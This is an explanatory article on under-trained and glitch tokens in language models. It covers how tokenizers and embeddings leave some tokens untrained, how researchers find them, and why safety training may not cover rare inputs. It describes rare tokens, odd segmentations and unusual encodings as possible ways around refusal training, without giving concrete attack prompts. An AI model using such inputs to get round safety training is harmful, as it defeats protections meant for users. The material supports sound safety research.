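# Under-trained tokens and other rare inputs that safety training may not cover

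## How models read text and learn to refuse

A large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single byte. A separate program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Once a model can predict text, its developers usually add safety training, which uses examples and preferences to teach the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

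What a model learns at either stage depends on its training data. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example. The makers of Font Awesome, a popular set of icons for websites, publish their code under the account name FortAwesome. When a user writes "fort awesome", with a space, the model describes an icon library, but when the user writes "fortawesome", it describes a game about building forts. The tokenizer turns the first spelling into ordinary tokens and the second into a glitch token, a vocabulary entry on which a model fails simple tests such as repeating it.

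A wrong answer about icons does little damage, but similar failures could affect refusal, which models also learn from text, and from much less of it than they learn language from. If one missing space can make a model lose track of the subject of a question, a rare token, an unusual segmentation, a little-used script or an odd encoding might get a harmful request past safety training. Whether and how often this happens depends on the coverage of safety training, which is the set of possible inputs on which it produces the intended behaviour.

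### From text to tokens

Most current tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method from 1994. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to text for use in translation. Translation systems with a list of 30,000 to 50,000 words had no good way to handle a word outside the list, and languages like German form new compounds all the time. BPE avoids this problem by starting from single characters and repeatedly joining the most frequent pair of neighbours.

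Their sample program runs on a tiny corpus that contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Each word starts as a string of letters followed by an end-of-word mark, here a dot. The pair "e" and "s" appears nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". Two other pairs also appear nine times, so the program picks whichever of the three it counted first.

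| Merge | Pair | Count | Effect on a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | newest: n e w es t · |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | newest: n e w est · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | newest: n e w est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | low: lo w · |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low: low · |

The corpus has ten different letters and the end mark, so the vocabulary starts with eleven entries and holds sixteen after five merges. The number of merges is the only setting. To split new text, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. It splits "lowest" into "low" and "est·", even though the word never occurs in the corpus. The tokenizer never removes entries, so "es" stays in the vocabulary even though every "es" in the corpus is now part of "est". Leftovers like this are one reason some tokens get little or no training.

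Production tokenizers follow the same recipe with a few changes. They usually work on bytes instead of characters, and because a byte has only 256 possible values, they can encode any text in any script. They also run far more merges. The ten models that Tang and colleagues tested have vocabularies from 32,000 entries (Mistral-7B) to 262,144 (the Gemma 4 models). Finally, production tokenizers normally forbid merges across word boundaries, so the space in "fort awesome" stops the two words from merging. Without the space, merges can run through the whole string and produce a single entry, as they did for the icon library's name.

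For a given text and tokenizer, this procedure always gives the same result, called the canonical tokenization. Other tokenizations are usually possible. The entries "lo", "w" and "est·" also spell "lowest", but the tokenizer would never produce that split. A model given it would receive a different sequence of numbers for the same word.

Because a tokenizer merges the sequences that occur most often in its training corpus, it produces long tokens for the languages that dominate the corpus and splits words in other languages into short pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, whereas English tokens mostly match whole words.

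### From tokens to vectors and back

The model uses a token's number only as an index to look up the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. With V entries in the vocabulary and d numbers per embedding, the input matrix has V rows and d columns. The network's layers then transform these vectors based on the surrounding text. The model multiplies the final vector h by the output matrix, which has d rows and V columns, to get one score for every vocabulary entry. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

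The two matrices have the same size once one is turned on its side, so a developer can use a single matrix for both jobs. Press and Wolf recommended this "tying" in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016), after finding that it improved prediction in the recurrent networks of the time. Tying also saves memory, and the proportional saving is larger in small models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, calculate that the embedding matrices make up over 73% of the parameters in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model but only about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version. Developers tend to tie smaller models and leave larger ones untied. The Qwen3 family ties its models up to 4 billion parameters and unties them from 8 billion, and Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are untied. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists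 Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 as tied.

Whether the two matrices are tied matters for rare tokens because training updates them differently. On the output side, every prediction updates every token's row. The error signal for token j is (p − y)·h, where p is the probability the model gave to j, and y is 1 if j was the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A token that is never correct therefore still gets a small push away from h at each step. On the input side, a token's row receives an error signal only when the token occurs in the text. Land and Bartolo (2024) point out in *Fishing for Magikarp* that otherwise only weight decay, a routine shrinking of weights during training, can change the row. In an untied model, the input embedding of an absent token therefore stays near its starting value or drifts towards zero. In a tied model, the shared embedding is moved by the many predictions in which the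 token was the wrong answer.

Lopardo and colleagues measured how strongly the output side dominates a tied matrix. They used a linear map to align the matrices of a tied and an untied version of the model OLMo-1B, then compared the vectors token by token. The tied matrix had a mean similarity of 0.72 to the untied output matrix and 0.53 to the untied input matrix. The two versions had trained on different releases of the data, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable, but a second pair of models gave the same ordering. The bias also shrank when the researchers amplified the input-side signal during training, which is better evidence that the imbalance between the input and output signals causes it.

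### What each stage of training teaches about refusal

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a body of text, which for Llama 3.1 405B was more than 15 trillion tokens. This produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with a similar request about gravity. A base model has read refusals and could produce one where the context suggests it, but it is trained to predict likely text, with no special weight on refusing. Developers can filter toxic material out of the pretraining data. According to Jurafsky and Martin, this makes models somewhat less toxic but also worse at detecting toxicity, and the filters often flag harmless text in minority dialects such as African American English.

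Supervised fine-tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but on a collection of prompts and example answers, with the error computed only on the answers. Some of the answers are refusals. In one textbook example, the prompt asks how to obtain someone's social security number, and the answer is a refusal explaining that doing so without consent is illegal. Training on many such pairs makes the opening words of a refusal likely after similar prompts. This training does not include examples of bad answers to avoid.

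Preference training fills that gap. Each item has a prompt and two replies, one that a human or another model chose and one that they rejected. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, a parent going out to see a film asks the chatbot to impersonate them in a chat with their daughter, who is home alone. The chosen reply declines and suggests a babysitter, and the rejected one agrees. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares how much more likely each reply has become than it was under the starting model, and adjusts the weights to make the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Pairs can also train against needless caution. When the prompt asks what malaria is, the chosen reply defines it and the rejected one says it doesn't know. Both stages adjust the weights from pretraining, including the embeddings.

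Safety data can be a small share of the data used for fine-tuning and preference training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the published recipe of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers disclose their training data, with 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, a safety dataset in that mix, contributes 10,957 examples and 2,203 pairs, about 0.5% and 1.5% of the totals. By comparison, one set of synthetic mathematics problems contributes almost 150,000 examples. A model that learns to refuse from a dataset of this size has to generalise well beyond it, because users can phrase a harmful request in countless ways.

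### How researchers score refusals

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. It should be reported separately for harmful requests, where a high rate is good, and harmless ones, where a high rate means the model is declining ordinary questions. The unsafe-output rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully, according to a judge.

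Refusals and unsafe outputs don't always add up to 100% of a model's replies to harmful requests. Suppose a model receives 100 such requests, refuses 80 and answers 5 harmfully. The other 15 replies might misread the request, wander off the subject or offer harmless generalities. Those 15 count as failures if researchers report only the refusal rate, but as successes if they report only the unsafe-output rate. This matters for glitch tokens because a model that mistakes an icon library for a game can also misread a harmful request.

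The harmless test requests should look as much like the harmful ones as possible, or a model could score well by reacting to alarming words. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, build matched pairs by replacing the dangerous phrase in a harmful request with something innocent. For example, the name of an explosive in "How do I make ___ at home?" could be replaced with "bread". In their results, looking only at harmful requests would have hidden a large difference between two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B. Both had an unsafe-output rate of 0.4% on translated requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts, but Qwen refused 3.5% of the matched harmless requests and GPT-OSS refused 31.8%.

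Test sets contain many thousands of replies, so a second language model, called a judge model, grades most of them against written criteria, and researchers check samples by hand. Tang and colleagues compared their judge with two human annotators on 100 random outputs and found 93% agreement. With a sample that small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. The disagreement between judge and humans is also larger than an unsafe-output rate of a few percent, so a gap of one or two points between models may not reflect a real difference.

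The labels on the test requests can also be wrong. Safety experts who reviewed prompts for Neuwinger and colleagues, giving 600 judgments in 11 languages, agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They often considered the softened version still harmful. Some of what the study counts as over-refusal may be reasonable caution, so the 31.8% for GPT-OSS is probably too high. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-OSS and Qwen, though, since both models received the same prompts.

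Studies also use different settings to generate replies. Neuwinger and colleagues and Tang and colleagues always take the model's most likely next token. *Olmo 3* (2025), which scores safety after each stage of post-training, instead samples replies with some randomness, so a model may refuse a prompt on one draw and answer it on the next. Comparisons within a study are therefore more reliable than comparisons across studies.

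### Rare tokens, rare requests and unreadable input

Discussions of glitch tokens and safety tend to run together some properties that can occur separately.

An under-trained token is a vocabulary entry that occurred rarely or never in the model's training data. Anyone with access to that data could identify these tokens by counting how often each vocabulary entry occurs. Land and Bartolo reserve the word "untrained" for tokens with clear signs that they never occurred.

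A request can be rare in safety training even if every token in it is common. Neuwinger and colleagues describe existing safety datasets as heavily English-centric in both language and culture. A harmful request in another language, or one about a local extremist group, can resemble very little in a model's safety data even if all its tokens appeared millions of times in pretraining.

Only testing a model can show whether it can read an input. Tang and colleagues ask each model to repeat a token exactly, spell it, and count its characters, and they label the token a glitch if the model fails any of these tasks. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 22,026 of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. Llama-3.1-70B has the same vocabulary but failed on 15,878, so the vocabulary cannot fully explain the failures. The standard is also strict, because about a quarter of the 8B model's failures were on the counting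 task alone, and a model can miscount the letters of a word that it otherwise uses correctly.

The model in the opening example fails more seriously on "fortawesome", because it gets the meaning wrong. That failure does not show how often the token occurred in pretraining, or whether the model would still refuse a harmful request that contains the token.

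## How vocabulary entries go untrained and how they are found

Glitch tokens came to wide attention in early 2023 through *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023), which describes a method for generating prompts that lead a model to a chosen output. The method works because tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins found the glitch tokens by accident while exploring this property. They sorted the embeddings of the 50,257 tokens in the GPT-2 and GPT-3 vocabulary into clusters and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each one. The same few strings kept coming up, whatever the cluster was about, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" (a Reddit username with a space in front), "TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". Many of these tokens were close to the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary.

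The researchers learned little from web searches, so they asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", and it reliably answered "distribute". They then asked a GPT-3 model to repeat every token in the vocabulary, gave the few thousand failures to ChatGPT in lists of 50, and ended up with 374 tokens that caused trouble. They judged about 241 of these "merely confused", often because the token was a piece of a word. For example, ChatGPT repeated "ignty" as "sovereignty". They called the remaining 133 or so "truly weird". GPT-3 responded to some of these with evasions, spelled others as unrelated words, and answered a few with insults.

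Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that OpenAI had built the vocabulary from raw web text, including Reddit threads, game logs and the code behind online shops, then trained its models on more selective text that left much of this out. The models would have had almost no chance to learn what the tokens meant. The researchers offered this only as a partial explanation. By 14 February ChatGPT no longer showed the behaviour, although an older GPT-3 model still did.

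### Why some entries get no training

Land and Bartolo's survey of open models includes a comparison that is close to an experimental test of this explanation. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were both trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. GPT-J's developers reused the GPT-2 tokenizer, whereas GPT-NeoX's developers built a new one of almost the same size from the Pile. Land and Bartolo confirmed 200 under-trained tokens in GPT-J and only 10 in GPT-NeoX. SolidGoldMagikarp is among the 200, though not among the tokens they confirmed in GPT-2.

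GPT-NeoX is also about three times as large as GPT-J, so the tokenizer might not fully explain the gap. Pythia 6.7B is close to GPT-J in size but has the same tokenizer and training data as GPT-NeoX, and it has almost as few under-trained tokens as GPT-NeoX. OLMo also uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it has nearly as many under-trained tokens as GPT-J.

| Model | Source of the tokenizer | Training data | Confirmed tokens |
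|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | the Pile | the Pile | 10 |
| Pythia 6.7B | the Pile | the Pile | 14 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's web text | the Pile | 200 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | the Pile | Dolma, a newer collection | 175 |

Some of the highest counts of under-trained tokens come from models whose developers adopted a large tokenizer and extended it. Qwen1.5 32B uses an OpenAI tokenizer that Alibaba enlarged from about 100,000 entries to more than 150,000. Land and Bartolo tested 2,966 of its tokens and confirmed that 2,450 were under-trained.

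A string can be common enough to get a vocabulary entry and still be almost absent from training. BPE counts how often a pair occurs, not how many documents it occurs in, so one repetitive file can be enough. The developers of StarCoder2, an open model for programming, published the data behind their tokenizer, which allowed Land and Bartolo to trace some of its strangest entries. Several long ones came from a single document that demonstrated long variable names in Java by repeating a run of filler Latin. A group of Swiss German words came from one file of solutions to a Wordle game. A LessWrong post, *glitch token catalog almost a full clear*, traced GPT-2's tokens by searching a public recreation of its training data. It found a source for all but two of the tokens that earlier investigators had failed to identify. The traced tokens were therefore probably rare in GPT-2's training, not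 absent from it.

Differences in text cleaning have the same effect as differences in data. GPT-2's tokenizer has entries for the tab and the carriage return (an invisible character that Windows places at the end of each line), but both appear untrained, probably because they were removed before the text reached the model. In the Mistral models, most under-trained tokens are runs of punctuation that end in a carriage return. The Yi model has entries such as "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". A line break is normally written as a backslash and an "n", and it looks like a program dropped the backslash and left the "n" attached to the next word.

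Even a tokenizer built from data that matches the model's training data has some rarely used entries, because BPE keeps the intermediate tokens it creates while building longer ones. GPT-2's vocabulary includes both "TheNitromeFan" and "TheNitrome", and the shorter token appears only when the name occurs without "Fan". Tang and colleagues found a more ordinary example in Qwen3.8-27B, where "rastructure" is a glitch token but "Infrastructure" is not. Text rarely contains "rastructure" without the letters that precede it in "infrastructure", so the model seldom receives that token.

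These leftovers probably become more common late in the merging process, once the tokenizer has used up the most frequent pairs. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two tokenizers that shared the first 90% of their vocabulary. For the last 10%, one continued to merge pieces within words, and the other could also join whole words that often occur together. The study trained a small Llama model with each tokenizer and looked for embeddings that resembled those of dummy tokens absent from the data. The model whose tokenizer could join words had far fewer such embeddings. This suggests that joining common words makes better use of the last few thousand entries than continuing to merge only within words, at least for the Indian languages the tokenizer was designed for.

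Some entries cannot occur in correctly encoded text. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, writes each character as one to four bytes, and 13 of the 256 possible byte values never appear in it. A tokenizer with an entry for every byte value therefore has at least 13 entries that never appear in ordinary text. Merging also creates entries that hold part of a character, such as two bytes of a three-byte Chinese character. If the tokenizer always adds the third byte, the two-byte entry is never used.

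Developers also reserve entries on purpose, so they can assign them a role later without changing the tokenizer. AI21's Jamba model has 1,543 special tokens, only one of which had been trained. Reserved entries are usually harmless, as long as the software in front of the model stops users from typing them. Other entries go unused by mistake. In Cohere's Command R models, developers added more than 1,400 emoji tokens by hand, but the tokenizer never produces them. But some markers that should be untrained, such as those for hidden words, show signs of training, probably because programming guides mention them in ordinary text.

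### Finding under-trained tokens in the weights

Land and Bartolo designed a search for under-trained tokens that needs only the tokenizer and the model's weights, because few developers publish the training data needed to count how often each token appears.

The search for under-trained tokens begins with the tokenizer. Each vocabulary entry is converted back into text, and that text is tokenized again. If the result differs from the original entry, no text leads to that entry, and it is labeled unreachable. Unreachable tokens and tokens that hold only part of a character are set aside because it is hard to write a test prompt that contains them.

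Next they rank the remaining tokens by how untrained their embeddings look. For a model that uses one matrix for both input and output, they start from a set R of entries that are almost certainly unused, such as reserved tokens or impossible bytes. If eᵢ is the output embedding of token i, the mean unused embedding is

u = (1/|R|) · Σ eᵢ, summed over every i in R,

and the distance of any token j from it is

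D(j) = 1 − (eⱼ · u) / (‖eⱼ‖ ‖u‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so D is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect D. For example, if u is (3, 4), a token at (6, 8) has a distance of 0 and a token at (4, −3) has a distance of 1. Tokens that are never the correct next token receive nearly the same updates throughout training and end up pointing in nearly the same direction, so a small D suggests that a token is under-trained.

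For a model with separate matrices, Land and Bartolo use a simpler measure, the length or norm of the token's input embedding xⱼ:

N(j) = ‖xⱼ‖ = √(xⱼ₁² + xⱼ₂² + … + xⱼd²).

A small value again suggests that a token is under-trained, because tokens absent from the training data usually keep small input embeddings. This measure needs no reference set, but it depends on how the developers trained the model. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to use its output embeddings instead.

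Ranking tokens by how suspicious they look gives no natural cut-off, so the researchers test the model on the top 2%. They use three prompts that make an ordinary token very easy to produce. One shows a device repeating the same string many times and stops just before the next repetition. For each prompt, they let the model generate three tokens and record the highest probability it gives to the token being tested at any point. They confirm that token as under-trained only if this probability is below 1% for all three prompts.

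Land and Bartolo could check the ranking on OLMo because its developers shared counts of how often each token occurred in training. Both the norm and the distance tracked those counts closely, from tokens that never occurred up to the most common ones. They also ran the 1% test on all 49,575 eligible tokens. It confirmed 191, of which 175 were among the 993 in the top 2%. About 18% of the tokens in the top 2% were confirmed, against 0.03% of the rest. Testing only the top 2% would have missed 16 of the 191 confirmed tokens, or 8%, but required about one-fiftieth as many tests.

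The cut may miss more under-trained tokens in other models. In Qwen1.5 32B, 83% of the tested tokens failed, so many more probably lie just below the cut. The confirmed count cannot exceed 2% of the vocabulary, and in that model it comes close to that limit. Across the survey, Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary as under-trained.

The results of the 1% test also depend on more than training frequency. Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 under-trained tokens in Gemma 2B but 800 in Gemma 7B, although the two models share a vocabulary. Command R has 306 and the larger Command R+ has 75. A bigger model may be able to repeat a token after fewer occurrences in training. The test can also flag a token that was trained. Jamba's start-of-text marker clearly appeared in training, but only as an input, so the model gives it a probability of about one in a hundred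 million as an output.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released with open weights in August 2025, show that embedding norms can help identify untrained tokens but can also mislead. The models' vocabulary of about 200,000 entries belongs to the same tokenizer family as those of GPT-4o and GPT-5. About 936 tokens form a separate group with very small norms, centred on 2. Nearly all of them are reserved special tokens. The rest are one unusual five-byte sequence and 13 single bytes, which include the 11 highest byte values, never used in UTF-8. Almost every entry that looks wholly untrained would therefore be hard for a user to enter in normal text.

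Surprisingly, many of the non-English tokens with the largest norms are junk, such as Chinese phrases from gambling and pornographic websites. GPT-5 and gpt-oss translated some of these correctly but failed on many others, whereas Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, translated all of them. A search for small norms would miss these tokens, although they cause the failures it is meant to find. It is unclear why their norms are so large. The successful translations show that training included at least some of the phrases, so they may be rare rather than absent. The relation between norm and frequency in OLMo does not hold for every model.

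Developers of closed models don't release weights, but researchers can test these models using under-trained tokens found in open models with a related tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the tokenizer that Llama 3 and Qwen later extended, so Land and Bartolo took under-trained tokens from open models and asked the closed ones to copy them exactly in a piece of code. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o failed on many of them. Claude 2.1 had trouble with some fragments from Anthropic's published Claude 2 tokenizer, while the Claude 3 models handled them correctly, which fits with Anthropic having changed its tokenizer. Failures can also be evidence of which model another was built from. Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat tokens that are typically under-trained in Llama 2, which supported earlier evidence that Mistral had built it from Llama 2 70B. The same approach works for GPT-5. When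 asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it responded with a word in Malayalam.

### Searching with behavioural tests

Other researchers have looked for tokens that a model handles badly, whether or not those tokens are under-trained. Testing a whole vocabulary with several prompts per token can take hours, so they have mostly worked on choosing which tokens to test first.

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes GlitchHunter, which relies on the tendency of glitch tokens to have similar embeddings. GlitchHunter first connects each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer tokens. A clustering algorithm then divides this network into groups. GlitchHunter tests about 5% of the tokens in each group and discards the groups in which it finds no glitch tokens. It builds a new network from the remaining tokens and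 repeats the process until no more groups are discarded. It counts every token that remains as a glitch token.

GlitchHunter tests a token with the three tasks that Tang and colleagues later adopted (repeating, spelling and counting) and counts it as a glitch if it fails any of them. Li and colleagues ran these tests on the full vocabularies of eight open models and used the results as the standard for judging GlitchHunter. On average, 99.4% of the tokens it reported were glitches by that standard, but it found only 63.2% of all the glitches. It took about 83 minutes per model, compared with 365 for a full scan. The method is useful for finding some glitches quickly but unsuitable for a complete list, because the search can drop a whole group of tokens when the 5% sample misses the glitches in it.

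GlitchMiner follows the model's uncertainty. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, ask a model to repeat a token and begin its answer for it, so that the next token should be the target. They then measure the entropy of the prediction:

H(t) = −Σ p(v) · log p(v), summed over every vocabulary entry v,

where p(v) is the probability the model gives to v when the prompt contains token t. If the model puts 99% on one token and 1% on another, the entropy is about 0.06. If it spreads its prediction evenly over 100 tokens, the entropy is about 4.6. Wu and colleagues found that glitch tokens had higher average entropy than normal tokens in every model they tested.

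Calculating the entropy for every token would require as many runs of the model as a full scan, so GlitchMiner estimates it. It starts from one token c and finds the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings. The gradient ∇H(c) describes how the entropy would change if the embedding of c moved slightly in any direction, which gives an estimate for each neighbour:

Ĥ(t) = H(c) + ∇H(c) · (eₜ − e_c).

The estimate is reliable only over short distances, so the search stays among near neighbours. GlitchMiner tests the eight tokens with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest true entropy, and repeats. It confirms a token as a glitch only if the model fails on three differently worded requests to repeat it.

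Wu and colleagues compared the three methods on ten models by counting the confirmed glitches among each method's first 2,000 candidates. GlitchMiner averaged 980, Land and Bartolo's ranking 886 and GlitchHunter 83. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Land and Bartolo's ranking had found more after 1,000 candidates (664 to GlitchMiner's 568), but GlitchMiner had found more after 2,000 (1,164 to 935). Embedding norms seem to find the clearest cases quickly, while the entropy search does better on the less obvious ones. On the Qwen2.5 model, which has many under-trained tokens, Land and Bartolo's ranking was still slightly ahead after 2,000.

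Searching by entropy can also miss glitch tokens. If a model confidently replaces a token with the same wrong word every time, as ChatGPT did with SolidGoldMagikarp, its entropy on that token would be low, and GlitchMiner would rank the token near the bottom.

GlitchQuiz returns to testing every vocabulary entry. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced it in a study of the unsafe outputs that glitch tokens can cause. It uses the same three tasks as GlitchHunter, with a wider range of prompts. In the later *GlitchPatch* study, Tang and colleagues applied the tasks to every entry in ten vocabularies. To pass, a model had to repeat the string byte for byte, list its characters in order and give an exact count. For tokens that hold only part of a character, they asked for bytes instead of letters. Because they did not rank or sample the tokens, their counts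 of glitch tokens do not depend on any assumption about embeddings.

### Why the counts differ so much

These methods find very different numbers of under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B, or 0.4% of its vocabulary, while GlitchQuiz flags 22,026 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, or 17%. The two models' vocabularies are the same size, and most of the difference comes from how the methods test tokens.

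| Study | Condition for counting a token | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | probability below 1% on all three prompts; top 2% only | 556 | 0.4% |
| Wu and colleagues | fails three requests to repeat it; first 2,000 candidates only | 1,164 | 0.9% |
| Tang and colleagues | fails to repeat it exactly | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Tang and colleagues | fails to repeat or spell it | 16,579 | 12.9% |
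| Tang and colleagues | fails to repeat, spell or count it | 22,026 | 17.2% |

The character-counting task accounts for part of the gap. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 5,447 tokens fail only this task. Across the ten models, 15% to 29% of glitch tokens fail only on counting. Tang and colleagues defend the task because the models count correctly for at least 80% of each vocabulary, so a failure reflects the token and not just the model's arithmetic. That is reasonable, but the model's skill also seems to matter a good deal. In Llama-3.1-70B, only 2,390 tokens fail on counting alone, and this drop accounts for half of the difference between the two Llama models' glitch token totals.

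Without the counting and spelling tasks, GlitchQuiz still finds 21 times as many tokens as Land and Bartolo, probably mainly because it counts more responses as failures. Suppose a model asked to repeat a token gives it a probability of 5% and gives some other token 60%. The model will output the wrong token, so GlitchQuiz records a failure. Land and Bartolo would pass it, because 5% is above their threshold. They also include many examples of correct repetition in their prompts and take the best of several attempts, whereas GlitchQuiz requires an exact match. Many vocabulary entries begin with a space, and a model that drops the space fails even if it has read the word correctly. Land and Bartolo's 2% cut also limits them to 2,540 candidates in this vocabulary, but that probably matters less, because the full scan of OLMo added only 16 tokens to the 175 they already had.

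Counts also vary widely for Llama 2 7B, an older model with a vocabulary of 32,000 entries. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 tokens in it. In the chat version, Wu and colleagues confirmed 532 of GlitchMiner's first 2,000 candidates, and the full scan by Li and colleagues implies a total of about 2,300. This difference also helps to explain why GlitchHunter did well in its own evaluation but badly in GlitchMiner's, because most of the tokens that Li and colleagues counted as glitches would not count under a test that requires three failed repetitions.

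The broader definitions include tokens that are not under-trained. Li and colleagues counted how often their glitch tokens occur in three popular collections of chatbot conversations and instructions. On average, the tokens make up more than 2% of the text. For Vicuna-13B, a model built on Llama, they make up 6.7% of one dataset, or about 325,000 of its 4.9 million tokens. Tokens that frequent are unlikely to be rare in pretraining. Examples include "doesn", the first part of "doesn't", and "wurden", a common German verb form that one model repeated as "werden". GPT-4 has some glitch tokens because of its safety training. When Li and colleagues asked it to repeat an insulting word, it refused, and they recorded the refusal as a failure.

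Glitch tokens also vary between models that use the same tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share about 65% of their glitch tokens, while the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 share only 34%. If glitches came mainly from too little pretraining on certain tokens, two models with the same vocabulary and similar data should fail on largely the same ones.

The low figures are therefore better estimates of how many tokens a model has barely been trained on. They are probably somewhat too low, since Land and Bartolo left out partial characters and used a strict threshold. The high figures measure how often a model makes errors when it handles a token as a string of characters, which matters to someone who wants a product name copied correctly.

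### A look-alike in Claude Opus 5

People also use the term "glitch" for cases unrelated to rare tokens. In late July 2026, users noticed that Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, sometimes gave bizarre replies to short messages. *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, another LessWrong post, describes one such case. Its author sent a message that began "see the below" and had nothing below it. Instead of asking for the missing text, the model produced text that read like another person's prompt. The author first thought that Claude had leaked other users' messages. When asked where the text had come from, the model consistently attributed it to the author's own message.

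Tang and colleagues cite this post as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models. But "see", "the" and "below" are among the most common words in English, so an under-trained token is an unlikely cause. The post's author came to think that Claude was behaving like a base model and continuing what looked like an unfinished prompt. Other users had mixed success reproducing the behaviour. One got it about 70% of the time, while another failed in more than 30 attempts on Anthropic's website and succeeded only through the API.

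A hobbyist's experiments with a related trigger support the explanation. Austin's Nerdy Things, in *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, describes more than 1,300 calls to the model, many containing only a divider line like those that separate parts of a document. Claude often responded with a whole story or essay. In one test, the message consisted of the opening settings of a web page and stopped after the word "post". Some replies began with "_id" or "_title", extending that last word as if the model were still writing the same file. When the author cut off an ordinary sentence mid-word, Claude pointed out in all 12 trials that the message seemed incomplete.

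The clearest evidence comes from changing the instructions before the message. With no instructions, Claude responded to the divider with a document in 7 to 10 of every 12 trials. With an added line saying that Claude was chatting with a user, it produced no documents in 24 trials and asked for clarification every time. An under-trained token would have the same poor embedding with or without that line. If the cause were instead ambiguity about whether the input was a conversation or a document, the line should change the response. The experiments used dividers rather than the phrase "see the below", so they support this explanation of the original case only by analogy.

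## Why safety training may not reach rare inputs

Safety training can change how a model responds to a token by updating the token's own embedding or the layers that process every token. The embedding gets useful updates only if the token occurs in the safety data, and many rare tokens probably don't. But the layers are shared, so a refusal learned from common words can carry over to rare tokens.

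### What training does to an absent token

When a model reads a batch of text, each position i starts with a vector vᵢ, a copy of the input embedding of the token at that position. Let xₖ be the input embedding of token k, and L the model's error on the batch. In an untied model, xₖ affects the error only through those copies, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂xₖ = Σ ∂L/∂vᵢ, summed over every position i that holds token k.

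The gradient for a token's input embedding is a sum with one term for each time the token occurs in the batch, so it is exactly zero for a token that doesn't occur. Optimizers with momentum carry over part of earlier updates, which can keep changing a token's embedding for a few steps after the token occurs, but this doesn't happen for a token missing from all the safety data. Fine-tuning computes the error only on the answers, but tokens in prompts still receive a gradient because the answers depend on the prompt through attention.

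Unlike an absent token's input embedding, its output embedding is pushed slightly away from the model's final vector by every prediction. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* shows that a tied model, which uses the same embeddings for input and output, adds the input and output gradients together. Safety training therefore moves an absent token's embedding in a tied model, but this only makes the token a less likely output and teaches the model nothing about what the token means in a request.

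*AF-Muon* (2026) trained a model with tied input and output embeddings, using only the output part of the gradient, only the input part, or both. The validation loss was 3.76 with the output part, 4.05 with the input part and 3.74 with both (lower is better). The two parts pointed in almost unrelated directions, so the output part is a poor substitute for the input part when the input part is missing.

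Weight decay can change a row that gets no gradient at all. At each step it multiplies the row by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. After T steps, the input embedding of an absent token in an untied model has the length

‖xₖ(T)‖ = ‖xₖ(0)‖ · (1 − η₁λ) · (1 − η₂λ) · … · (1 − η_Tλ).

In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this formula on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model with public training data. The formula predicts that an unseen embedding shrinks by a factor of roughly 200 to 500 billion over the model's pretraining run. They found 251 embeddings close to zero, 250 of which had almost the same length, about 3.4 × 10⁻¹². None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens, while every token that did occur had an embedding length between 0.11 and 0.60. They also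 checked 291 open model repositories for near-zero embeddings that ordinary text can reach, and found some in 67 of the 190 untied models and in none of the 101 tied ones.

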